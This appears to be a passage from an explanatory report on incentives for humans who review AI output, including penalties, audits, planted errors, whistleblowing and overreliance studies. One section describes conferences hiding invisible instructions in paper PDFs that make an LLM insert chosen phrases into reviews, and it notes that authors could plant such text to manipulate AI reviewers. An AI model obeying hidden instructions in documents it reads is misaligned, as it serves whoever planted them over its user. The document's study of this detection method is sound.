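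The penalty is twenty times as large at the lower error rate, but the reviewer incurs it a twentieth as often, so the expected loss is 25 cents a file in both cases. To keep the job as attractive as before, the insurer must add 37.5 cents a file to the salary, 25 cents for the expected penalties and 12.5 cents for the reviewer's effort. It gets the 25 cents back in penalties, so the extra care costs it 12.5 cents a file.

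| Scheme that produces an effort of 0.5 | Amount at 2% errors | Amount at 0.1% errors | Expected transfer per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct decision | $25 | $500 | $24.75, rising to $499.75 |
| Bonus for a faultless batch | $41 | $824 | About $0.50 at both rates |
| Bounty for each error caught | $25 | $500 | $0.25 at both rates |
| Penalty for each missed error that surfaces | $50 | $1,000 | Reviewer pays $0.25 at both rates |

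Some errors surface more often than others. Claimants may appeal if the insurer wrongly refuses them, but they have good reason to keep quiet if it wrongly pays them. A reviewer who is penalised only for errors that surface will therefore be wary of refusing claims and will approve doubtful ones. In principle, the insurer could set a larger penalty for the errors that seldom surface, but it would need to know how many go undetected.

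### What limits a penalty

The penalties in the table look affordable because the example assumes that effort costs the reviewer little. If an effort of 0.5 cost the reviewer $6.25, or seven and a half minutes at $50 an hour, all the amounts would be fifty times as large. The penalty would be $2,500 at an error rate of 2% and $50,000 at 0.1%. A reviewer who owns only $10,000 could lose no more than that, so at the 0.1% error rate they would put in an effort of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

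In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1991) start from the result that the best fine can equal everything a person owns, because such a large fine lets the authorities spend less on detection. They show that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally less than the wealth of the richest people and may be less than that of most people. Poorer people cannot pay a very large fine, so deterring them requires a higher chance of detection, and a smaller fine is then enough to deter everyone else.

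Most people also dislike large, uncertain losses, so the risk of a large fine helps to deter them. In Becker's model, a risk-averse person fears a small chance of a large fine more than a large chance of a small fine with the same average cost. But this risk also makes the job less attractive, and the employer has to compensate for that, as with Holmström's repairman.

Most people would consider a $50,000 penalty unjust for an error that cost $2,000. It would also be pointless, because at an error rate of 0.1% an effort of 0.5 would cost the reviewer $6.25 and save the insurer only $1. When effort is this costly, less care is worth having as the AI system improves. The insurer never needs a penalty larger than the harm divided by the chance that the error surfaces, which here is $4,000. With that penalty, the reviewer bears the full harm on average and chooses an effort of 0.8 when the error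 rate is 2% and 0.04 when it is 0.1%. At both of these effort levels, a little more care would cost as much as it saves.

A penalty of $50,000 therefore makes sense only if a missed error does at least $25,000 of harm. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour can easily do that much, so operators' inability to pay is most serious in the work where care matters most. It is also harder to keep penalties proportionate to harm when errors are seldom discovered. If only one error in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be ten times the harm.

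Even operators who work as hard as the principal wants will miss some errors. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who checks 2,500 files a year with an effort of 0.8 would still incur about five penalties of $4,000. The insurer would have to add that $20,000 to the salary, plus compensation for the risk, or people would refuse the job. The offer would also select reviewers poorly, because it would appeal more to people who overrate their skill than to those who judge it correctly.

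### When firms stop paying for care

A firm that can neither impose large penalties nor afford large rewards may settle for careless work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who chooses between high effort, at cost cH, and low effort, at a smaller cost cL. High effort always produces good output, while low effort produces it with probability q (different from the catch rate q(e) in the claims example). The firm pays w for good output and nothing for bad output, since it cannot fine the worker.

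A careful worker ends up with w − cH, and a careless one can expect qw − cL. The worker therefore takes care only if w − cH is at least qw − cL, which rearranges to

w ≥ (cH − cL) / (1 − q)

If low effort means approving whatever the AI system recommends, 1 − q is the system's error rate. When care costs the worker an extra $1, the firm must pay $50 for good output at an error rate of 2% and $1,000 at 0.1%. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, call a similar mechanism in finance a free-riding effect. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the worker can command more pay.

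Fahn and colleagues mostly hold q fixed and assume that AI lowers the cost of both high and low effort, but lowers the cost of low effort more. Suppose that good output is worth $30, low effort produces it 80% of the time, and another job would be worth $9 to the worker. Before AI, low effort costs the worker $2 and high effort $5. The firm must pay $15 to get high effort, which leaves it $15. It can get low effort for a flat $11, which leaves it $13 on average, so it pays for high effort.

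AI then reduces the cost of low effort to $0.50 and that of high effort to $4.50. This widens the gap between them from $3 to $4, so the firm must now pay $20 for careful work, which leaves it $10. A flat wage of $9.50 gets careless work and leaves $14.50. The firm therefore switches to the flat wage, although care would still add $6 of output for $4 of extra effort. Both sides are worse off even though the work is easier, as the firm's profit falls from $15 to $14.50 and the worker's gain after the cost of effort falls from $10 to $9.

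A firm that foresaw this would not adopt the AI system, but it may have no choice. Fahn and colleagues point out that workers can use chatbots without telling anyone, and that each worker gains from doing so as long as the pay scheme stays the same. The firm then has to adapt its pay and job descriptions to what workers already do. At an insurer, the reviewer might still approve refusals, but for lower pay and without really being expected to use judgement.

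The firm is more likely to keep paying for careful work if its workers have good alternatives. In the example, it would choose careful work again if the worker could be more than $13.50 better off elsewhere, because even careless work would then require a high wage. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that stronger unemployment benefits could help preserve jobs that pay for careful work.

Their result depends on AI saving more effort on careless work than on careful work. They cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI mainly helped people reach an acceptable standard. A tool that found the relevant policy clause for a claims reviewer could have the opposite effect, by making recommendations easier to check. Cachon similarly argues that firms should make inspection faster and easier.

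### Giving operators more to lose

An employer can discourage carelessness without fines by paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere, which economists call an *efficiency wage*, and dismissing those it discovers have been careless. A reviewer who earns $10,000 a year more than in the next best job, and expects to stay for five years, would lose about $50,000 if dismissed. This threat works even if the reviewer has no savings.

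The employer, however, must pay the premium to every reviewer, including those who would have been careful anyway. If it judges carelessness by missed errors, it will sometimes dismiss a good reviewer who was unlucky. Replacing a trained person is expensive, so managers may hesitate to carry out the threat of dismissal, and reviewers will notice if they hesitate. The threat also does little to deter someone who already plans to leave.

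*Deferred pay* avoids some of these problems. The employer withholds part of people's pay and releases it later if no serious error has surfaced, even if they have left by then. This suits errors that take years to discover, such as a missed diagnosis. It need not cost the employer much more, because lower pay now funds higher pay later. But people with rent to pay may be unable to wait, and new employees have little deferred pay to lose. Employees also have to trust an employer that saves money whenever it finds them at fault. An outside trustee could hold the money and decide who gets it, but would still need evidence of who missed which error.

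## Random checks, planted errors and reports from colleagues

Paying reviewers by results works badly when the AI system is good, but the insurer can collect better evidence without watching anyone constantly. In a *random check*, it closely inspects a randomly chosen share of ordinary files. It can also insert *planted errors*, cases with a known mistake, and see who catches them. Colleagues can provide evidence too, since they often notice carelessness that a manager never sees.

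### Random checks

A random check deters carelessness if the inspector can recognise it. Let r be the share of files that the insurer inspects and F the penalty for failing an inspection. A carelessly reviewed file fails with probability d, and a carefully reviewed one fails by mistake with probability a. If carelessness saves the reviewer effort worth g, the reviewer will be careful if

r × (d − a) × F > g

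Suppose the insurer inspects 5% of files, and 80% of careless reviews and 10% of careful ones fail when inspected. If carelessness saves the reviewer $5 a file, the penalty for failing must exceed about $143 to deter it. A careful reviewer would still lose an average of 71 cents a file in undeserved penalties, which the salary has to cover.

If an inspection costs $25, as much as watching a review, the cost averages $1.25 per file across all the files. At an error rate of 2%, care is worth $20 a file, so the insurer still gains after paying for the inspections and the reviewer's $5 of extra effort.

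This inequality does not depend on the AI system's error rate, but it would if the inspector checked only whether the final decision was right. With the earlier figures for how often reviewers catch errors, the penalty would then have to exceed $10,000 at an error rate of 2% and $200,000 at 0.1%. For this reason, the impossibility theorems of Yin and colleagues cover spot checks of accuracy. They also cover schemes that compare one operator's answers with another's, since two reviewers who confirm every recommendation agree perfectly.

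An inspector therefore needs evidence of how the reviewer worked. The reviewer's notes may help, or the inspector could phone the reviewer an hour later and ask which document settled the claim. Where careful reading leaves no such evidence, d is hardly larger than a, and no reasonable penalty is enough.

As in Becker's account of policing, the insurer could save money by inspecting less and raising the stakes. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that there may be no best contract, because the principal can always gain by inspecting even less and paying more. In one example, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, who must spend another 1 on an inspection to recognise it. A principal who always inspects and pays 1 for good work keeps nothing. One who inspects a tenth of the time and pays 10 when an inspection finds good work keeps 0.9, because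 the agent's expected pay is still 1 but inspections now cost only 0.1 on average. Inspecting one time in a hundred and paying 100 leaves 0.99.

One proposed remedy is to forbid paying more for an inspected result than for an uninspected one, so that an inspection can lower the agent's pay but never raise it. If a reviewer earns $20 a file and can lose no more than that, the insurer has to inspect about 36% of files. If a failed check can also cost the reviewer a $500 bonus, inspecting 1.4% is enough.

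Their other remedy does not assume that the principal can commit to an inspection rate. That assumption is optimistic. Each inspection costs $25 and rarely finds anything once reviewers are careful, so a manager with a tight budget has good reason to skip it.

Some people respond to inspection rates. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied telephone fundraisers who earned more when they reported more pledges and so could gain by inventing some. The company phoned back a sample of the supposed donors, and the researchers varied how much checking the employees could observe. A significant share of employees cheated more when checks seemed rarer. Many others did not react, and the difference was related to how well they thought the employer treated them. An insurer would probably also find that checks change the behaviour of only some reviewers,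 without knowing in advance which ones.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. In some villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% and announced this beforehand. Olken measured missing spending by comparing the villages' accounts with engineers' independent estimates of the price and quantity of everything that went into each road. The higher audit rate reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. In the working-paper version, he calculated that this was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

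The experiment is good evidence that audits deter people, but weaker evidence that low inspection rates do. It compared a guaranteed audit with a 4% chance of one, so it didn't measure how much a 4% chance deters people compared with no audits. If failing an audit has mild consequences, inspecting 5% of files may do little.

### How planted errors sustain effort

Yin and colleagues get around the rarity of AI errors by adding some. Applied to the claims reviewer, their mechanism has these steps:

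1. For each file, the claims software makes a random draw. With probability ρ, it shows a wrong recommendation on a claim whose correct answer the insurer already knows. Otherwise it shows the model's usual recommendation.
2. The reviewer knows ρ but not which files contain a planted error, and chooses an effort e.
3. If the reviewer corrects a planted error, the insurer pays a bonus b. Ordinary files earn no bonus, whether the decision is right or wrong.

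A little more effort raises the chance of catching an error at the rate q′(e) and the burden of effort at the rate c′(e). If μ(b) is the value that the reviewer places on the bonus, the reviewer increases effort until

ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the expected gain from slightly more effort, and the right side is the cost of that extra effort. The error rate p appears on neither side, so the reviewer's effort no longer depends on how good the AI system is.

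In the claims example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the condition for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk becomes e = ρb. If the insurer plants errors in 5% of files and pays $10 for each one caught, the reviewer exerts an effort of 0.5 and catches half of them. The insurer then expects to pay 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents a file, whatever the error rate. Rewarding every correct decision would cost almost $500 a file at an error rate of 0.1%.

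Planted errors also make penalties affordable. When an effort of 0.5 cost the reviewer $6.25, sustaining that effort at an error rate of 0.1% required a penalty of $50,000. If 5% of files contain planted errors, a penalty of $500 for each one missed is enough, and a reviewer with $10,000 in savings could pay it.

The insurer must also pay for reviews of the planted files, from which it learns nothing about those claims because it already knows the answers. At a salary of $20 a file, planting errors in 5% of files adds about $1.05 to the cost of each ordinary one. At an error rate of 0.1%, where an effort of 0.5 saves only $1 a file, the scheme would lose money. The insurer could instead plant errors in 1% of files and pay $50 for each catch. That would produce the same effort and cut the cost of the extra reviews to about 20 cents per ordinary file, but the reviewer would earn a bonus on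 only one file in 200.

Yin and colleagues tested the mechanism in simulations. In one, a model predicted whether respondents to a Pew Research Center survey approved of the candidates' messages after the 2020 U.S. election, and simulated annotators corrected its predictions. The aim was to estimate average approval as precisely as possible on a fixed budget. Planted errors, combined with a method for choosing which predictions to check, achieved the same precision as three other methods at about 80% lower cost. In a similar test on protein data, the saving was about 70%.

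The simulated annotators chose their effort according to the formula, so these savings depend on real people doing roughly the same. In a further test, the annotators put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the effort the formula predicts. The method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives, which suggests that it can tolerate lazy annotators but doesn't show that it can handle ones who try to game the test.

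### Baggage screeners and data annotators

Airport security has long used a version of this idea, known as threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fake and can examine the actual bag. The machine also alerts a screener who misses it, and supervisors can see how many fake threats each screener detects.

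Few jobs need planted errors more than airport baggage screening. Real bombs are so rare that nearly every screener has a perfect record of not missing one, so paying for that record would reward nearly everyone equally. The planted threats are only images on a screen, so they delay a passenger by a few seconds at most.

Companies that pay people to label data for AI models mix test questions with known answers into the work. When annotators see an AI system's suggested label and the suggestion is right, these questions do little to motivate them, because someone who accepts every suggestion would pass. Yin and colleagues therefore count ordinary test questions among the schemes that fail as AI improves.

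Some questions have no known answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who choose the better of two chatbot responses. Developers use these choices to train large language models (LLMs). Two careful people may disagree, so comparing an annotator's choice with an expert's is a poor test of whether the annotator paid attention. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves when they judge the same pair twice. In their model, careless annotators choose at random, so their two answers would match only half the time.

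They then compare two ways to base pay on these checks, a bonus for scoring above a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the score. Both do worse than a contract written with perfect knowledge of the annotator's quality, but the shortfall shrinks as the company checks more answers. With n checks, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n for steadily rising pay and to 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus. Doubling a large number of checks therefore halves the shortfall for steadily rising pay but cuts it by only about 30% for the threshold bonus.

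The assumption that careless annotators choose at random is questionable now that they can ask a chatbot. Someone who pastes both responses into the same model each time and copies its choice will probably give consistent answers without reading them. The check might then rate this annotator above a careful one who wavers because they find the two responses almost equally good.

### Hidden instructions for peer reviewers

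In 2026, two machine-learning conferences hid instructions in the papers they sent out for peer review, to catch reviewers who broke the rules on AI use. The hidden instructions tested whether reviewers stayed within permitted uses, not whether they noticed mistakes.

Some reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had agreed not to use LLMs at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told an LLM to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, and a person checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

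ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the offending reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned reviewers that this could happen. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission on which an offending reviewer is an author, whatever its merit. This is a powerful penalty, because a researcher may value a paper far more than any fine a conference could collect. It also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review, although it gives them a reason to care how their colleagues behave.

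The method missed many violations. It mainly catches people who give the PDF to an LLM and paste in the result, and it was publicly known for almost the entire review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey, taken after the reviewing, in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM. The conference had over 17,000 reviewers. If half of them were under the ban and broke it at the same rate, there were about 1,900 violators, nearly four times as many as the organisers caught. This estimate is rough because the 1,486 respondents may not have been typical.

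Other reviewers worked under a looser policy that let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers did not use the hidden phrases against this group, and 36.5% of its respondents reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallowed. The higher figure is consistent with deterrence but does not prove it, because the two groups had different rules and reviewers could say which policy they preferred.

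Dudík also reports a randomised comparison in which the choice of policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or final decisions, though reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the looser policy. Because so many people broke both policies, the comparison cannot show what a ban would do if everyone obeyed it. Still, it suggests that the organisers were punishing a broken promise rather than clearly worse reviewing, and they declined to judge the quality of the flagged reviews.

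The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) hid instructions in papers later in the year, and some reviewers noticed. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover saw one because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents. He assumed the paper's authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online.

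Auer objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews. Honest reviewers may well welcome a trap that catches people who leave them with more of the work, especially if it rarely affects anyone else.

Hidden instructions could also help detect misuse on private devices, which deployers find hard to monitor. An insurer could hide text in its claim files that tells a chatbot to use certain phrases, then search reviewers' written reasons for those phrases. This might expose a reviewer who uploaded a file to a chatbot at home, but probably not one who photographed the screen, since a photograph would not capture invisible text.

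### Where planted errors fail

If reviewers can recognise every planted error before making an effort, they have no reason to read anything else. Yin and colleagues show that partial recognition does less damage. Effort depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary file contains a planted error. If this belief falls from 5% to 4% in the claims example, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

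The most convincing planted errors are real mistakes by the AI system that someone later corrected. Artificial ones are easier to produce in large numbers but may look odd, so Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two. They also note that planted errors can be somewhat unnatural if finding a mistake takes much more work than fixing it, as in proofreading. Over the years, reviewers may get better at recognising any kind of planted error.

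Planted errors can also harm the people whose cases the operators handle, as Auer's initial rejection of an innocent paper illustrates. The claims software must withdraw a false refusal before a letter goes out, even if the reviewer confirms it. A hospital could safely show a radiologist an old scan with a known tumour that the software has marked as clear. Adding a false mark to a current patient's scan is riskier, because a mistake in removing it could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. An engineer who approves an AI agent's actions could receive a planted command to delete a database, as long as other software blocks the command whatever the engineer decides. It would be irresponsible to test a safety driver by sending a pedestrian in front of the car on a public road.

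Planted errors also test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. If the model and the reviewers all misread the same policy clause, nobody at the insurer will know to plant that error. A bonus for catching planted errors may encourage reviewers to look for familiar types of error and neglect others. Random checks can help if the inspectors decide ordinary files again from scratch, because they may find new kinds of error that the insurer can then plant.

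### What colleagues notice and report

Reviewers who work together may know which of them read the files. A colleague's report can cover months of conduct, so reports can deter carelessness even if they are infrequent. Suppose carelessness saves a reviewer $5 on each of 2,500 files a year, or $12,500 in total. If dismissal would cost that person $50,000, carelessness doesn't pay once it carries more than a 25% chance each year of a report that leads to dismissal.

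But reporting a colleague is unpleasant and usually doesn't benefit the person who does it. In Olken's experiment, encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring the road projects had little effect on average, and it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. One likely reason is that workers were owed the wages personally, while missing materials cost each villager only a little. Reviewers may similarly report colleagues whose mistakes create work for them but ignore those whose mistakes hurt only claimants.

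The insurer may also be unable to prove that a colleague's report is true. It can still use the report to decide whose files to inspect, so that the penalty depends on the inspection and not on the colleague's report alone.

AI laws mostly protect people who report problems rather than pay them. Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation such as dismissal or demotion, and an employer that treats a whistleblower badly must prove that it did so for another reason. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports but, like the AI Act, offers no reward for reporting.

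These laws are better suited to reports about organisations than to reports about individual colleagues. The AI Act places its human oversight duties on deployers and providers, so a reviewer who reports a careless colleague may not be reporting an infringement. Once those duties apply, and if the AI system counts as high-risk, someone who reports that the insurer allows thirty seconds for each file might have a stronger case. SB 53 does not cover an insurer or hospital that only uses an AI system.

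Some older American laws reward people who report wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who sue over fraud against the government can usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. A hospital employee might be able to use this law if the hospital knowingly billed a public insurer for false diagnoses that an AI system had generated and nobody had checked. But one careless reviewer will seldom cause a loss large enough for such a case. An employer could offer smaller rewards, but these might tempt people to accuse rivals falsely, and a team in which everyone skims the AI's output may still keep quiet.

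### When an AI system replaces a colleague

Colleagues can deter carelessness without reporting it. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another. Each member sees whether the previous person made an effort, while the principal sees only whether the project succeeds and pays each member for success. Under the cheapest pay scheme that keeps everyone working, a member who sees the previous person shirk does best to shirk too. Cheng and colleagues call this a "domino effect". It deters shirking because anyone who shirked would cause everyone after them to stop working.

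Suppose three people handle a complex claim. The first assembles the documents, the second assesses them, and the third approves the payment. Effort costs each of them the equivalent of 1 unit of pay. The team gets the claim right with probability 0.8 if all three make an effort, 0.4 if two do, 0.2 if one does and 0.1 if nobody does. If the first person shirks, the others follow, and the chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.1. A payment of 1/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 1.43, for success is therefore enough to keep the first person working. The second person needs 1.67. The third needs 2.50, because nobody works after them who could respond by shirking too.

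If an AI system takes over the assessment, it always makes an effort, which costs the principal 1, but it does not react to what the first person did. If the first person shirks, the AI system carries on, the third person sees nothing wrong, and the chance of success falls only to 0.4. The first person now needs 2.50 to keep working.

| Who does the work | First person's pay for success | Second person's | Third person's | Principal's expected cost |
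|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.48 |
| AI system in first place | – | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| AI system in second place | 2.50 | – | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| AI system in third place | 1.67 | 2.50 | – | 4.33 |

Putting the AI system in the middle raises the total cost, even though the system costs 1 and the person it replaces cost an average of 1.33. Putting it at either end saves the principal money because the two remaining people still work next to each other. Cheng and colleagues find that in a team of three, the best plan never replaces the middle person and always involves some randomness. In this example, replacing the first person half the time and the third person the other half lowers the cost to 4.27. This works only if team members cannot tell whether a person or an AI system did the previous step.

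In the model, the AI system cannot tell a manager that the documents are incomplete, though a real one could. That might deter the first person more effectively than a colleague would, since colleagues may be reluctant to report each other. Cheng and colleagues consider a cruder alternative, an AI system that can shirk as people do, and find that the principal would prefer it to one that always works. An insurer that puts an AI system between two people could get a similar benefit by having it stop and alert someone when it receives a badly prepared file.

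## Why operators accept AI output without checking it

An insurer can use checks and planted errors to find out which reviewers approve wrong recommendations, but not why. The reason matters because a reviewer who has concluded that careful reading isn't worth the effort may respond to a bonus, while one who can no longer concentrate after three hours probably needs a break.

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's output when the operator's own judgement would have been better. Psychologists have mostly looked for its causes in how people think and pay attention. Some economists and computer scientists argue that much of it is a rational response to incentives, since operators do all the work of checking and often get little of the benefit.

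### Automation bias, fatigue and justified trust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of looking at the evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake this can cause. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour the machine didn't mark, and a commission error by ordering a biopsy because of an obviously false mark.

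Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and map positions. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

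Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They underestimated its reliability, guessing about 81% when it was 94%. Relying on the aid improved their results on average but also caused almost all their omission errors.

Fatigue is a decline in what people can do as they keep working, with or without an AI system. Trust is justified when accepting the system's output improves the result. If a reviewer working alone would decide 90% of files correctly and the AI system is right on 98%, accepting everything is better than working alone, even though some errors will get through. An accepted error is therefore weak evidence of overreliance unless the principal also knows how well the operator would have done alone.

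Some operators rely on AI too little. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, and his collaborators studied hundreds of radiologists, according to Wharton Human AI Research. The AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that the predictions were often based on the same information they were using themselves.

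### When accepting is rational

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how overreliance can arise without any bias or fatigue. In their model, an operator either accepts the AI system's answer or solves the case independently. The choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI system's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that the operator's own answer would be right.
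- γ is the operator's reward for a correct final answer.
- β is the operator's penalty for a wrong one.
- λ is the cost to the operator of solving the case, in time and mental effort.

Accepting gives the operator an average of

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

and solving the case gives

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

The operator accepts if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β turns this condition into

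P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If effort were no burden, the operator would rely on their own judgment or the AI system's output, whichever was more likely to be right. Because effort is a burden, the operator will defer to the AI system even when it is less accurate than they are, by up to λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a claims reviewer is right on 95% of files when she works them out herself, and the AI system is right on 90%. She gains $20 from a correct decision, loses $20 from a wrong one, and would give up $5 to avoid the effort of a careful review. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $20, or $16. Working out the file herself is worth 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $20 − $5, or $13. She therefore accepts the AI's answer, and would do so for any system that was right more than 82.5% of the time. For her to do the work herself, the gap between reward and penalty would have to grow from $40 to more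 than $100. The gap would have to be larger still if the AI system improved, which is the contracting paradox again.

Whether her choice is bad for the insurer depends on how much a wrong decision costs it. If a wrong decision costs $2,000, five extra percentage points of accuracy are worth $100 a file, and the insurer loses that because she won't spend $5 of effort. If a wrong decision costs only $50, the extra accuracy is worth $2.50, which is less than the effort, so the insurer should want her to accept the AI's output. This would still count as overreliance under the usual definition, which compares accuracy and ignores effort.

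The rule assumes that the operator knows both probabilities and either checks a file fully or accepts it unchecked. Real reviewers can also glance at a file, and they may misjudge both the AI system's ability and their own.

### Paying people to solve the problem themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for operators who solve a case independently and get it right. The operator then accepts only if

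P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/P_H makes the last term zero, so the operator again goes with whoever is more accurate. For the reviewer above, that bonus would be $5/0.95, or about $5.26.

They tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, 60 for each of three payment schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI system's answer and confidence level, then chose to follow the answer or solve the task themselves. Those who chose to solve it picked a category on a second screen, where the AI's answer no longer appeared. People usually did better than the AI on a third of the photographs, worse on another third, and about equally well on the rest. Under each scheme, participants could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed £1.

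| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving correctly | – | 3p on every photograph | 6p if the AI's confidence was low |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI answers followed | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Rate of choosing "solve" but giving the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
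| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the number of answers that people followed outright but hardly changed accuracy. The fixed bonus lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and the targeted bonus raised it by 1.0. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but the gain from the targeted bonus was only 0.09 standard deviations. A gap that small between two groups of 60 people would ordinarily be well within the range of chance. The fall in acceptance was more than ten times as large relative to the variation between people, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

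The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a higher mental load. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs completed gives a rough estimate of 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one. An employer that wanted the most correct answers in a fixed time might well prefer the fixed bonus, or none, to the targeted one.

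The fixed bonus also led people to game the scheme by pressing "solve" and then submitting the AI's suggestion from memory. Some of the answers that matched the AI's must have come from people who looked carefully and agreed, but several participants admitted choosing to solve photographs for the money when they already accepted the AI's answer. The targeted bonus reduced the problem because it paid nothing extra where the AI was confident.

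Both schemes paid people for making a visible choice and then answering correctly, not for hidden effort. Similarly, an insurer that paid reviewers to tick a box marked "I assessed this claim myself" would get more ticks, whether or not reviewers assessed more claims themselves. Paying them to catch planted errors would give the insurer better evidence that they check, because they would earn nothing by copying the AI system's answer.

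### How a small difference in skill changes behaviour

Operators can also respond very differently to the same incentives. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The model predicts that workers will switch abruptly between these options.

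In the main example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The worker succeeds 75% of the time. The AI system succeeds 65% of the time, and using it doesn't reduce the worker's payoff. Suppose that doing the task by hand reduces the payoff by 1. The expected payoff is then 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 for manual work and 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 for unchecked AI output.

Suppose that, with the same effort, one worker would catch 34.7% of the AI system's errors and another would catch 35.4%. Handing over the task and checking it is worth just under 3.5 to the weaker checker, who therefore does everything by hand, and just over 3.5 to the stronger checker, who hands over everything. The stronger checker's success rate then falls from 75% to about 74.3%, and the employer is slightly worse off with the more skilled worker.

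The switch does more harm when people can barely check AI output. Once the burden of manual work exceeds 1.4, they go from doing every task by hand to accepting every answer unchecked, and their success rate falls from 75% to 65%. A small rise in workload could cause this.

The switches are complete because all tasks in the model are alike, so whatever is best for one is best for all. A real reviewer would more likely hand the easy files to the AI first. Huang and colleagues find that the main results hold when tasks differ in difficulty, but the model still predicts how rational workers would behave and doesn't document how real ones do. The model suggests that an insurer shouldn't infer from one reviewer's careful work that a colleague with almost the same test scores will also be careful.

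### What higher stakes fail to change

If overreliance comes from weak incentives, raising the stakes should reduce it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong.

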